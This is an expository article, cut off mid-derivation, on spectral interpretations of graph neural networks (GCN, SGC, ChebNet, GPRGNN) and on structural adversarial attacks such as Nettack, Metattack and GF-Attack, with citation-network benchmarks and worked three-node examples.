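# Spectral interpretations of graph neural networks and their adversarial robustness

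## Graph signals, frequencies and attacks on graphs

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as scientific papers that cite one another. It computes its prediction for each node from the features of that node and its neighbours. Using the neighbours' features usually improves the predictions, but it also makes the edges part of the input, so anyone who can add or delete edges can tamper with the result. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) was the first study of such tampering. Its attack reduced the share of targeted nodes that a standard graph neural network classified correctly from 90% to 1%.

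The spectral interpretation describes these models in signal-processing terms. Just as an audio filter can let low notes through and damp high ones, a graph neural network passes some frequencies of a signal on a graph and suppresses others. Researchers have used this description to explain why changing a few edges does so much damage and to design models that are more robust to such changes. They disagree about which property of the filter matters.

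### Node classification and its test data

Most of this work concerns one task, node classification. Every node belongs to one of a few classes, somebody has labelled a small part of the nodes, and the model has to infer the classes of the rest. The usual test data are three citation networks: Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Each node is a paper, each edge a citation, and the class is the paper's topic. The features describe the text. In the version of Cora that Zügner and colleagues used, they record which words occur in the abstract, and the seven classes include neural networks, theory and probabilistic models. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, a large comparison of attacks and defences, give these sizes:

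| Network | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,069 | 1,432 | 7 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 3,668 | 3,703 | 6 |
| Pubmed | 19,717 | 44,325 | 500 | 3 |

Datasets with the same or similar names can be different graphs, so two papers that report accuracy "on Citeseer" may not be using the same one. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) used Cora-ML, a network related to Cora, with 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Their version of Citeseer keeps only the largest connected component but has 3,757 edges, more than the table lists for the whole network.

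During training, the model has the features and edges of all nodes, including the ones it will later classify, whose labels are withheld. Experimenters typically provide the labels of 10 to 20% of the nodes and test the model on the rest.

A few labeled papers help classify many others in these networks because papers mostly cite papers on the same topic. Homophily is the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed have high homophily, so they are called homophilic. In a heterophilic graph, most edges join nodes of different classes. Ngo and colleagues use two such graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, for contrast.

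### Frequencies on a graph

Defining frequencies on a graph requires writing the graph as a matrix. The adjacency matrix A has a row and a column for each node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The degree dᵢ of node i is its number of edges. The normalised adjacency matrix Â divides each entry of A by √(dᵢdⱼ), so an edge between two nodes with many neighbours gets a smaller weight than one between two nodes with few. The normalised Laplacian is L = I − Â, where I is the identity matrix. Isufi, Gama and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Filters for Signal Processing and Machine Learning on Graphs*, classify A, Â and L as "graph shift operators", matrices that move values only along edges.

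A graph signal assigns one number to each node, so each column of a feature matrix X is a graph signal. In Cora, each column corresponds to a word, with a 1 at the papers that contain the word and a 0 at the others. Multiplying a signal x by Â replaces each node's value with a weighted sum of its neighbours' values. Multiplying x by L gives each node's own value minus that sum.

An eigenvector of L is a signal that L merely rescales: Lu = μu, where the number μ is the eigenvalue. Because L is symmetric, a graph with N nodes has N eigenvectors of length one at right angles to each other, and every graph signal is a weighted sum of them. Â has the same eigenvectors, with eigenvalues λ = 1 − μ. The graph Fourier transform finds the weights. Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012), in *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*, define the coefficient for the k-th eigenvector as

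x̂ₖ = Σᵢ xᵢ uₖ(i),

and the inverse transform, x = Σₖ x̂ₖ uₖ, rebuilds the signal. Ordinary Fourier analysis does the same with sine waves, which are the eigenfunctions of the Laplace operator on a line.

So far nothing explains why μ deserves the name of a frequency. The reason is an identity that holds for every signal x:

xᵀLx = Σ over edges (i, j) of (xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ)².

The right-hand side divides each node's value by the square root of its degree, then adds up the squared differences between neighbours. For an eigenvector of length one, the left-hand side is μ. A small eigenvalue therefore means that neighbours have similar rescaled values, and μ = 0 means that their rescaled values are equal. No eigenvalue is larger than 2, because (a − b)² is at most 2a² + 2b², and adding up this bound over all edges gives 2. An eigenvalue equals 2 only if the rescaled values at the two ends of every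 edge are negatives of each other.

Shuman and colleagues start from the plain Laplacian, the diagonal matrix of degrees minus A, for which the identity holds without the division by √dᵢ. Its eigenvector for μ = 0 has the same value at every node of a connected graph. For the normalised L, the eigenvector's value at each node is proportional to the square root of the node's degree, so a perfectly "smooth" signal is larger at well-connected nodes. The two Laplacians otherwise behave similarly. On a random sensor network, Shuman and colleagues counted the edges across which each eigenvector changes sign, and the count rose with the eigenvalue for both Laplacians.

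Low, middle and high frequency will mean Laplacian eigenvalues near 0, 1 and 2, which correspond to eigenvalues λ of Â near 1, 0 and −1. *Discrete Signal Processing on Graphs* (2013) instead starts from the adjacency matrix and orders its eigenvectors by total variation, which measures how much a signal changes from node to node. For Â, this gives the same frequency order.

### A path of three nodes

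The smallest graph that shows all three kinds of frequency is a path: node 1 – node 2 – node 3. The degrees are 1, 2 and 1, so both edges have weight 1/√2 in Â, and every other entry is 0. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors are:

| λ of Â | μ of L | Eigenvector | The same, divided by √dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | u₀ = (1/2, √2/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) |
| 0 | 1 | u₁ = (√2/2, 0, −√2/2) | (√2/2, 0, −√2/2) |
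| −1 | 2 | u₂ = (1/2, −√2/2, 1/2) | (1/2, −1/2, 1/2) |

The last column shows the frequencies. In u₀ all nodes agree. In u₂ each node has the opposite sign to its neighbours, and the two squared differences, 1 each, sum to 2. In u₁ the end nodes have opposite signs, but no edge joins them, and their contributions cancel at node 2. In this signal neighbours neither agree nor oppose each other, and multiplying u₁ by Â gives zero.

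Now take the signal x = (1, 0, 0), a single spike at node 1. Its coefficients are the first entries of the three eigenvectors:

x̂₀ = 1/2, x̂₁ = √2/2, x̂₂ = 1/2.

Adding the three components gives 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 1 at node 1, √2/4 + 0 − √2/4 = 0 at node 2, and 1/4 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 0 at node 3. A value confined to one node therefore has no single frequency. The squares of the coefficients are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so half of the spike is middle frequency, a quarter is low and a quarter is high.

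A graph filter multiplies each coefficient by a chosen factor and then transforms back. The function h that gives the factor for each eigenvalue is the filter's frequency response. Dong, Thanou and colleagues (2020), in *Graph signal processing for machine learning*, point out that if h is a polynomial nobody has to compute eigenvectors at all, because multiplying by powers of the matrix does the same job. Multiplication by Â itself is the simplest case, with h(λ) = λ. On the path it keeps the low component of the spike, deletes the middle one and reverses the high one:

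1/2 · u₀ − 1/2 · u₂ = (0, √2/2, 0).

Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because node 1 passes its value to node 2 with weight 1/√2. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) and its simplification, SGC, are built on linear filters of this kind.

### Attacks on the graph

In a structural attack, an attacker changes a small number of edges to make a model misclassify nodes. The budget Δ is the maximum number of edges the attacker may add or delete in total. Attackers can also alter node features, such as by inserting words into a paper's abstract, but the spectral debate is mostly about edges.

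In a targeted attack, the attacker focuses on one chosen node. The attack is direct if the attacker manipulates that node itself, and indirect if the attacker controls only other nodes. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for another one. In a non-targeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the accuracy over the whole graph.

Attacks also differ in their timing. An evasion attack changes the graph after the model has trained on the clean version, while a poisoning attack changes it before training. Zügner and colleagues regard poisoning as more realistic for node classification, because the nodes to be classified are already present during training. Poisoning is harder to compute, since each candidate change implies a new training run, but it is not necessarily less effective. Ngo and colleagues used Nettack, the attack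 from the 2018 paper, to change a single edge per target on the three citation networks. Averaged over four undefended models, 27.8% of the targets were misclassified under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning.

The last variable is the attacker's knowledge. Ngo and colleagues call an attacker white-box if it has the model's parameters and the labels, and black-box if it has neither. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, so it trains a surrogate model, attacks that, and hopes the damage carries over to the original. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises the attack against the particular defence under test. This difference matters when a paper reports that a new model is robust, because the attack may have been poorly suited to that model.

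### How Nettack and Metattack choose edges

Nettack is a targeted attack that uses a surrogate model. Zügner and colleagues remove the nonlinearity between the layers of a two-layer GCN, so the class scores of all nodes become Â²XW, where W is a single matrix of learned weights. (Their Â, like that of Kipf and Welling, includes an edge from every node to itself.) They train W on the clean graph and keep it fixed. For each edge that the attacker may add or delete, the algorithm calculates the target node's new row in Â² and uses it to compute the score of the best wrong class minus the score of the present class. This calculation is exact, and it takes little computation because only nodes within two hops of the target affect its row. The algorithm makes the change that increases this difference most, then repeats the process on the altered graph until the budget runs out. It also uses a statistical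 test to compare the graph's degree distribution before and after each change, and rejects any change that would make the distributions noticeably different.

The fall from 90% to 1% in the 2018 paper came from direct poisoning attacks on Cora-ML that changed both words and edges, with a budget of the target's degree plus two. When the attacker could manipulate only five neighbours of the target, the GCN still classified 67% of the targets correctly. Adding random edges from the target to nodes of other classes left 61% correct, so the choice of edges accounts for a large part of the damage. Nettack optimises against a surrogate GCN without the nonlinearity, which reduces to one fixed filter, Â². It therefore picks the edges that hurt that filter, whichever model is later used on the graph.

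Metattack, the method of Zügner and Günnemann, is a non-targeted poisoning attack that aims to find the graph that leaves a model least accurate after training on it. It treats the adjacency matrix A as a hyperparameter, a setting of the training procedure like the learning rate. It trains the same linearised GCN for 100 steps, then differentiates the final loss through those steps with respect to every entry of A. This derivative, the meta-gradient, estimates how adding an edge between two nodes would change the loss after training. If the two nodes already share an edge, the only possible change is to delete it, so the algorithm reverses the sign. It changes the pair with the highest score, retrains from new random weights and repeats. The attacker does not have the labels of the test nodes, so the strongest version guesses them with the surrogate and maximises the loss on those guesses.

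In 2019, Metattack raised the error of a GCN on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5% by changing 5% of the edges. Of these changes, 71.4% added edges between different classes and 15.3% deleted edges within a class, so the attack mainly lowers homophily. Lower homophily can't fully explain the increase in error, though, because a baseline that used all the true labels to add random edges between classes and delete random edges within them raised the error only to 18.0%.

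In another experiment in the same paper, Zügner and Günnemann changed 25% of the edges and then swapped weights between the models trained on the clean and damaged graphs. Weights from the clean graph reached 83% accuracy on the damaged graph, against 85% on the clean one. Weights from the damaged graph reached only 52% on the clean graph. Nearly all the harm came from the weights, so a purely spectral account of how far a fixed model's output moves would not explain most of it, at least for this attack.

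Both attacks are old for this field, but Nettack still works well on the graphs it was built for. In the 2026 comparison by Ngo and colleagues, it was the strongest of seven poisoning attacks on the three citation networks, with an average rank of 1.65 over budgets of one to five edges. On heterophilic graphs it nearly fails. With one changed edge per target on Squirrel, it made a GCN misclassify 2.8% of the targets, compared with 70.3% for a competing attack called PR-BCD.

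Attack success also depends on the choice of targets and the budget. Ngo and colleagues found that undefended models misclassified high-degree targets in only 5 to 28% of cases, depending on the attack. In the 2018 experiments, Nettack fooled 95% of the targets with a hundred or more neighbours, but the budget grew with the degree, so the attacker could make over a hundred changes to such a node. The normalisation in Â may explain why a fixed budget has so little effect, since it gives a new edge at a node of degree 100 a small weight relative to everything else the node receives.

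### The question for a frequency response

Suppose a model applies a filter with frequency response h and then a fixed set of weights. Changing a few edges changes the matrix Â, and with it the model's output. Does h predict how much the output can change? If it does, one could use the curve of h to compare models or design safer ones.

Adding an edge between nodes 1 and 3 turns the path of three nodes into a triangle. The eigenvalues of Â change from 1, 0 and −1 to 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the eigenvectors change too. The response h is the same function as before, but it now acts on different waves. Whether the new edge changes the output of the filter Â or Â² more depends on the signal. For a spike at node 1, the output of Â moves by a distance of 0.54 and the output of Â² by 0.35. For a spike at node 2, the distances are 0.29 and 0.61. A claim that some response makes a model robust is therefore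 also a claim about the signals that real features contain and the edges that attackers choose.

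## Reading graph convolutional networks as filters of different order

Some graph neural networks have a frequency response that can be written as a one-line formula, and others have no frequency response. The models behind the robustness debate can be ordered from most to least flexible. The most flexible is a filter with a free factor for every frequency. ChebNet restricts the filter to a polynomial with learned coefficients, and GCN and SGC use a fixed curve that training can only scale.

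### From a free filter to ChebNet

Let U be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors of L. The most general graph filter turns a signal x into

y = U diag(θ₁, …, θ_N) Uᵀx.

Uᵀ computes the Fourier coefficients, the diagonal matrix multiplies each by its own factor, and U transforms back. A network could learn the N factors from data, but Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, point out that the number of parameters then grows with the graph, the output at a node can depend on nodes arbitrarily far away, and multiplying by U takes on the order of N² operations. Learning the factors this way also complicates the study of attacks, because the factors belong to the eigenvectors of one particular graph, and after an edge changes there is no rule for which factor goes with which new eigenvector.

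Their model, ChebNet, makes the factor a polynomial function of the eigenvalue:

h(μ) = θ₀ + θ₁μ + … + θ_K μᴷ.

A filter of order K has K + 1 coefficients, however large the graph. (Defferrard and colleagues use K for the number of coefficients, so their K is one higher than the order.) The filter's output at a node depends only on nodes within K hops, because the entry of Lᴷ for nodes i and j is zero whenever the shortest path between them has more than K edges. Applying the filter takes K multiplications by a sparse matrix and doesn't require computing eigenvectors.

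ChebNet is named after the Chebyshev polynomials, which it uses in place of plain powers. They are defined by T₀(x) = 1, T₁(x) = x, and Tₖ(x) = 2xTₖ₋₁(x) − Tₖ₋₂(x). ChebNet applies them to a rescaled Laplacian, L̃ = 2L/μ_max − I, whose eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. Using Chebyshev polynomials makes the calculation more stable, and the possible filters stay the same because every polynomial of order K is a weighted sum of T₀ to T_K.

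On the path of three nodes, μ_max is 2 and L̃ is −Â, so the response of an order-2 ChebNet is θ₀ − θ₁λ + θ₂(2λ² − 1). The three coefficients can be chosen to give any factors at the three eigenvalues, 1, 0 and −1. For example, the coefficients 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 give (λ² − λ)/2, which removes the low and middle components and leaves the high one unchanged, so the design of ChebNet does not favour low frequencies.

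In practice, a layer has many input and output signals, and Defferrard and colleagues learn separate coefficients for each input-output pair. In matrix form, the layer computes Σₖ Tₖ(L̃)XΘₖ, with one weight matrix Θₖ for each order k. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Chebyshev Approximation, Revisited* (2022) notes that these matrices implicitly contain the filter's coefficients.

### GCN as the first-order case

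Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, adapted ChebNet to node classification and simplified it in several steps. They first set K = 1, so each layer reaches only one hop. They then set μ_max to 2, expecting the learned weights to absorb any error in scale. This leaves

θ₀x − θ₁Âx,

with the response θ₀ − θ₁λ. The response is a straight line that can slope either way, so the filter can still favour high frequencies. To reduce the number of parameters further, they set θ₀ = −θ₁ = θ and obtained θ(I + Â)x. Now the response is θ(1 + λ), and training can change only its overall scale. The factor is always largest in size at λ = 1 and always zero at λ = −1. The preference for low frequencies therefore enters the model at this step, although Kipf and Welling's stated reasons were overfitting and the number of operations.

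On the path, I + Â multiplies the low, middle and high components by 2, 1 and 0. Two applications give 4, 1 and 0, and ten would multiply the low component by 1,024. To avoid this growth, Kipf and Welling introduced what they call the renormalisation trick: they add an edge from every node to itself (a self-loop) and normalise afterwards. The result is the matrix

S = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2),

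where D̃ is the diagonal matrix of degrees after adding the self-loops. A GCN layer multiplies its input by S on the left and a learned weight matrix on the right, then usually applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The standard two-layer model is

softmax(S · ReLU(S X W₀) · W₁),

where softmax turns each node's scores into class probabilities.

Kipf and Welling compared these variants in a two-layer network with 20 labelled nodes per class. Their mean test accuracies, in percent, were:

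| Filter in each layer | Citeseer | Cora | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, order 3 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 74.4 |
| Chebyshev, order 2 | 69.6 | 81.2 | 73.8 |
| First order, two weight matrices | 68.3 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| I + Â | 69.3 | 79.2 | 77.4 |
| Â | 68.7 | 80.5 | 77.8 |
| S | 70.3 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| None (features only) | 46.5 | 55.1 | 71.4 |

Using the graph at all helps far more than the choice of filter, at least on Cora and Citeseer. The Chebyshev filters could have learned I + Â or Â, since both are polynomials in L, yet they did 3 to 4 points worse on Pubmed. Overfitting is a likely reason, because Pubmed's training set has only 60 labels and a wider range of filters helps only when there is enough data to pick a good one.

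### What the self-loops do

S is generally not a polynomial in Â, because self-loops change the normalisation differently at nodes of different degree. On the path, the degrees go from 1, 2, 1 to 2, 3, 2. The diagonal entries of S are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and each of the two edges has weight 1/√6. The eigenvalues change from 1, 0, −1 to 1, 1/2, −1/6. The middle eigenvector is still u₁, while the other two change slightly. The factors for the various filters are:

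| Filter | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Â | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Â² | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| I + Â | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (I + Â)² | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 1 | 1/2 | −1/6 |
| S² | 1 | 1/4 | 1/36 |

On this graph, Â² removes the middle frequency and treats the highest exactly like the lowest, so it is not a low-pass filter. Each application of Â moves values between the middle node and the ends, so after two steps a spike at node 1 becomes (1/2, 0, 1/2), and its only neighbour has a value of 0. S keeps part of the value in place at each step, so S² gives (0.42, 0.34, 0.17), which falls off with distance from node 1, as one would expect from smoothing.

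*Revisiting Graph Neural Networks* (NT and Maehara, 2019) describes the general case. Multiplication by Â has the response 1 − μ, which resembles a band-stop filter, one that removes the middle of the spectrum. The highest frequency, μ = 2, occurs only if some connected component of the graph is bipartite, as the path is, meaning that its nodes fall into two groups and every edge runs between them. On other graphs, repeated multiplication by Â does weaken the high frequencies, but slowly if the largest eigenvalue is close to 2.

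Self-loops lower every nonzero eigenvalue of the Laplacian, as NT and Maehara prove. Their argument uses the ratio

Σ over edges (i, j) of (xᵢ − xⱼ)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ + γ)xᵢ²,

where γ is the weight of the self-loops and the eigenvalues are the minima and maxima of this ratio over suitable sets of signals. A self-loop joins a node to itself, so it contributes no difference to the numerator. It does increase the denominator, so the ratio falls for every signal that varies along some edge. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, had proved this for the largest eigenvalue only. On the citation networks, they report that it drops from about 2 to about 1.5.

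Wu and colleagues also tested whether this affects accuracy by applying each matrix 2 to 10 times, followed by a linear classifier. With Â, accuracy fell noticeably at every odd number of applications, where the filter flips the sign of the high frequencies. With I + Â, accuracy tended to fall as the number of applications increased. S gave higher and more stable accuracy.

"Low-pass" is still only an approximate description of S², whose response falls to zero at μ = 1 and then rises again. At μ = 1.5, where the highest frequencies on the citation networks lie, S has the factor −1/2, so S² passes a quarter of the signal. Wu and colleagues themselves write "low-pass-type". How far the response rises depends on the graph. If every node has the same degree d, then S = (I + dÂ)/(d + 1), so a node's own value counts once and the average of its neighbours' values counts d times. For example, in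 a graph of two groups of ten nodes, with every node joined to all ten in the other group, the eigenvalue of S at the highest frequency is −9/11. S² multiplies that component by 0.67, against 0.008 for the middle frequencies. The self-loops have hardly any effect on such a graph, and S² is close to the band-stop filter Â². The low-pass reading therefore depends as much on the sparsity of graphs like citation networks as on the model.

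### SGC keeps the filter and drops the nonlinearity

Wu and colleagues suspected that most of GCN's accuracy comes from averaging over neighbours and little from the nonlinearities. They removed the ReLU between the layers, as Zügner and colleagues had done for Nettack's surrogate model, so the K weight matrices merge into one and the model becomes

softmax(SᴷXΘ).

This is SGC. The product SᴷX has no parameters, so one can compute it once before training. What remains is logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on the smoothed features. In 2019, Wu and colleagues measured these accuracies and training times:

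| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, accuracy | 81.4% | 70.9% | 79.0% |
| SGC, accuracy | 81.0% | 71.9% | 78.9% |
| GCN, training time | 0.49 s | 0.59 s | 8.31 s |
| SGC, training time | 0.13 s | 0.14 s | 0.29 s |

SGC's speed matters more on large graphs. On a graph of Reddit posts with 233,000 nodes, GCN ran out of memory. FastGCN, a variant that samples neighbours to save memory, took 270 seconds, and its original paper reported a score of 93.7. SGC took 2.7 seconds and scored 94.9, although the best competitor in the comparison scored 96.4.

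This table understates the uncertainty about how much accuracy SGC loses on the citation networks. When NT and Maehara trained both models on random splits of the same data, SGC scored 2.4 points below GCN on Cora and 4.0 below on Citeseer. Wu and colleagues had also tried random splits and found SGC marginally ahead on both datasets. They tuned SGC's regularisation separately for each dataset, while NT and Maehara used a short fixed schedule of 50 training epochs, which may explain why the results differ.

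On other tasks, SGC clearly performs worse than stronger models. Wu and colleagues found that it classified whole graphs about as well as GCN but far less well than a more expressive network, and in predicting the properties of molecules its error was 0.03, compared with 0.01 for the best models. *Dissecting the Diffusion Process in Linear Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) describes SGC as a linear version of GCN that relies only on linear features of the input.

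NT and Maehara built an artificial dataset to show where such a linear model fails. Its 4,000 points lie on two circles, one per class, and each point is joined to its five nearest neighbours. Smoothing moves a point towards others on its own circle, but a straight line still can't separate the circles. SGC classified 54.5% of the points correctly, barely better than guessing, while GCN classified 83.9% correctly. NT and Maehara then kept the fixed second-order filter but replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network with one hidden layer. The resulting model, gfNN, reached 84.6%. It also matched or beat GCN on Cora and Pubmed and came within 0.3 points of it on Citeseer. SGC's failure on the circles therefore comes from its linear classifier, not its fixed filter.

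### Why a low-pass filter works on citation networks

NT and Maehara then explain why a fixed filter can do so well. They assume that the observed features are a low-frequency signal plus noise spread evenly over all frequencies, and that the low-frequency part contains enough information to classify the nodes.

To test the assumption, they decomposed the features of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed into frequencies, kept only the lowest ones, and trained an ordinary neural network on the result. The network had access to the edges only through this filtering. Accuracy tended to peak when they kept about the lowest fifth of the spectrum or less. On Cora, adding higher frequencies only lowered accuracy.

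Under this assumption the graph convolution is a denoiser. Suppose the goal is a signal that stays close to the observed features but differs little between neighbours, with both criteria weighted equally. The exact solution has the response 1/(1 + μ), and its first-order approximation, 1 − μ, is the response of the graph convolution. More steps remove more noise, since the noise left after K steps depends on the probability that a random walk is back at its starting node after 2K steps, and this probability shrinks quickly. But each step also distorts the true signal a little, and the resulting error grows in proportion to √K. The best filter order balances these two effects and depends on how noisy the features are.

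NT and Maehara conclude that learning the weights inside a graph convolution layer is unnecessary. Their evidence comes from homophilic graphs, where neighbours share a class, so the labels form a low-frequency signal. In a heterophilic graph, the labels change along most edges, so a filter that removes high frequencies removes part of the signal the model should predict.

### Limits of the equivalence between SGC and ChebNet

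SGC and a one-layer ChebNet of order K both apply a polynomial of degree K to the graph and reach K hops. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2019) claim in *A Restricted Black-box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models* that the two models are equivalent, and they use this result to build an attack on the filter. The models are equivalent in degree but not in the range of filters they can learn.

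Multiplying the feature matrix X on the left mixes nodes, and multiplying it on the right mixes features. SGC's weight matrix Θ is on the right, so each class score comes from mixing the features into one signal and applying Sᴷ to it. Training sets the mixture for each class, but the filter is the same for all of them. ChebNet has a separate weight matrix Θₖ for each order, so training can give the second hop more weight than the first, or a negative weight.

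Chang and colleagues write SGC as (I + Â)ᴷXΘ, with I + Â in place of S. For K = 2, the filter expands to I + 2Â + Â², and Θ can't change the proportions 1 : 2 : 1. In their proof, they argue that because Θ is learned, (I + Â)ᴷ can be replaced with the sum of the Chebyshev polynomials T₀ to T_K of the same matrix, and a new weight matrix can compensate for the difference. This fails on the path. If s is an eigenvalue of I + Â, the sum for K = 2 is 1 + s + (2s² − 1) = s + 2s². For s = 2, 1 and 0, this gives the factors 10, 3 and 0, whereas (I + Â)² gives 4, 1 and 0. With a single feature, a weight matrix can only rescale the output, so it can't turn a ratio of 4 : 1 into 10 : 3.

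With enough features, the weights can compensate for the difference between the two filters. If every node has its own feature, XΘ can be any matrix, and new weights can reproduce SGC's scores exactly, but only on the graph used to calculate them. Once an attacker changes an edge, the two filters change differently and the scores diverge.

A second gap in the argument is that the ChebNet in their proof has no learned coefficients, since all the Tₖ enter the sum with weight one. A ChebNet of order 2 with learned coefficients can represent the filter (I + Â)² on the path, using 3/2, −2 and 1/2. It can also learn the high-pass filter above, which SGC cannot produce with any choice of Θ. The equivalence therefore holds in only one direction. A later, longer version of the work, *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge* (Chang, Rong and colleagues, 2021),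 classifies GCN and SGC as "fixed-filter" models and ChebNet as a "parameterized-filter" model. It limits its theoretical analysis to the fixed ones, which fits this narrower reading.

### GPRGNN learns one coefficient per hop

Between SGC's single fixed filter and ChebNet's many learned ones lies GPRGNN, the model of Chien, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Universal Generalized PageRank Graph Neural Network*. It first passes each node's features through an ordinary neural network f, which ignores the edges, and then computes

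Z = Σₖ γₖ Sᵏ f(X), for k from 0 to K.

The coefficient γₖ is the weight of the k-th step, and training sets all the γₖ together with f. The response is Σₖ γₖλᵏ, where λ is now an eigenvalue of S. Setting γ_K to 1 and the others to 0 gives SGC's filter. Another model, APPNP, fixes the coefficients at values that shrink with each hop.

Chien and colleagues prove that the filter is low-pass if its coefficients are nonnegative, they sum to one, and at least one beyond k = 0 is positive. On a connected graph with self-loops, every eigenvalue of S other than 1 has an absolute value below 1, and so do its powers beyond k = 0. The filter's response at each of these eigenvalues is a weighted average of its powers, so it is smaller in absolute value than the response at λ = 1, which is 1. It can still be 0.67, as in the example with two groups of ten nodes.

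Negative coefficients can make a filter emphasize high frequencies instead of low ones. Chien and colleagues show that γₖ = (−α)ᵏ, with α between 0 and 1, gives a high-pass filter if K is large enough. On the path, K = 2 is enough. With α = 1/2, the low, middle and high factors are 0.75, 0.81 and 1.09. SGC of the same order uses the same matrix and reaches the same nodes, but its factors are 1, 1/4 and 1/36, so a filter's order does not determine which end of the spectrum it emphasizes.

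GPRGNN uses this freedom on real data. On Texas, a heterophilic graph, the learned coefficients alternated in sign and shrank with distance. On Cora, they gave a lot of weight to distant hops instead. Chien and colleagues started from random coefficients, so the patterns came from the data.

### Order, layers and hops

Papers use K for the order of a filter, the number of layers or the number of propagation steps, and the three coincide only in some models. The number of hops a network reaches is the order per layer times the number of layers:

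| Model | Order per layer | Layers | Hops | What training can change in the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChebNet | K | M | K × M | K + 1 coefficients for each input–output pair |
| GCN | 1 | M | M | Scale only |
| SGC | K | 1 | K | Scale only |
| GPRGNN | K | 1 | K | K + 1 coefficients, shared by all signals |

Kipf and Welling compared a two-layer GCN, which reaches two hops, with a two-layer Chebyshev model of order 3, which reaches six. The comparison therefore varied the filter's reach as well as its shape.

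Adding hops also has different side effects in different models. In SGC, raising K adds no parameters and only sharpens the filter. The factor at λ = 1 stays 1 and all others shrink towards zero. On the path, S¹⁰ multiplies the middle component by 0.001. Eventually only the lowest-frequency eigenvector remains. Its values depend only on the degrees, so the features no longer distinguish the nodes, which is called over-smoothing. GPRGNN can avoid this by learning small coefficients for the later steps.

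In a GCN, each extra hop adds a weight matrix and a nonlinearity. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers, and found that networks with more than seven could be hard to train unless each layer's input was added to its output. They mention the growing neighbourhood and the growing number of parameters as possible causes. Making a GCN deeper therefore can't isolate the effect of filter order on accuracy or on vulnerability to attack.

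### What the nonlinearity breaks

A model has a frequency response only if it multiplies each frequency component by a fixed factor, but ReLU mixes the components. On the path, the signal u₁ = (0.71, 0, −0.71) contains only the middle frequency. ReLU sets its last entry to zero, which leaves a spike at node 1 that also contains the low and high frequencies. Applied to −u₁, ReLU leaves a spike at node 3 instead.

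In a two-layer GCN, the signal that reaches the output through one hidden unit has the form S M S x, where M is a diagonal matrix with a 1 at every node where the unit is positive and a 0 elsewhere. Without M this would be the filter S², but with M the product is generally not a polynomial in S. M also changes with the features, the weights and the graph, so the network as a whole has no frequency response, although each layer's linear step does. GPRGNN and gfNN apply their nonlinear part entirely before or after the propagation, so their filters keep an exact frequency response.

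ReLU does limited damage to smooth signals because it never increases the difference between two neighbours' values. NT and Maehara use this property to show that if a signal has no frequency above ε, then after ReLU at most a fraction √ε of its original squared size lies above frequency √ε. For ε = 0.01, at most a tenth of the original squared size lies above frequency 0.1. This bound is of little use for signals with strong middle or high frequencies, and an attacker who joins nodes of different classes creates edges whose endpoints are likely to have different features.

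Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the nonlinearity disturbs the filter of a multi-layer GCN. They still apply the SGC formula to such GCNs, arguing that Wu and colleagues' spectral analysis shows similar filtering in both models.

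## The view that the filter itself is the target

Nettack and Metattack both require labels, because the attacker has to train a surrogate model. Chang and colleagues designed GF-Attack (graph filter attack) to work without them. The attacker has the graph's edges and features but no labels, weights or predictions, and chooses which edges to change only by their estimated effect on the filter.

### Why the filter might be enough

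The argument is simplest for an evasion attack on SGC. Let F be the filter matrix, such as S², and F′ the same matrix after the attacker has changed some edges. The class scores then change by

(F′ − F)XΘ.

The weights Θ and the features X don't change, so an attack can alter predictions only by changing the filter F. If the filtered features FX stay the same at a node, so does its prediction, whatever the weights are.

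A second reason to target the filter is that many models share one. Chang and colleagues show that DeepWalk and LINE, two older methods that compute a vector for each node from the edges alone, also apply polynomial filters to a normalised adjacency matrix. An edge that disturbs the eigenvalues of this matrix should therefore affect all of these models. Chang and colleagues suggest that this is why attacks computed on one model often damage others.

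The argument shows that an attacker has to change the filtered features, but a large change may still do no harm. Suppose each node has two features and the trained weights Θ ignore the second. An attacker who doesn't know Θ could use the whole budget on the second feature without changing any predictions. How often this happens in practice is an empirical question.

### From low rank to a score for edges

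Without labels the attacker can't compute the classification loss, so it needs another measure of damage. Chang and colleagues start from earlier findings that the vectors produced by trained graph models have very low rank, meaning that a few directions contain nearly all of their variation. They infer that training implicitly shrinks the difference between these vectors and their low-rank approximation, and that an attacker should enlarge this difference.

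Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_N be the eigenvalues of the filter after the attack, with eigenvectors uᵢ. The rank-T approximation F_T keeps the first T components and drops the rest. The attacker wants to increase the squared size of what it drops:

‖FX − F_T X‖² = Σ sᵢ²cᵢ, for i from T + 1 to N,

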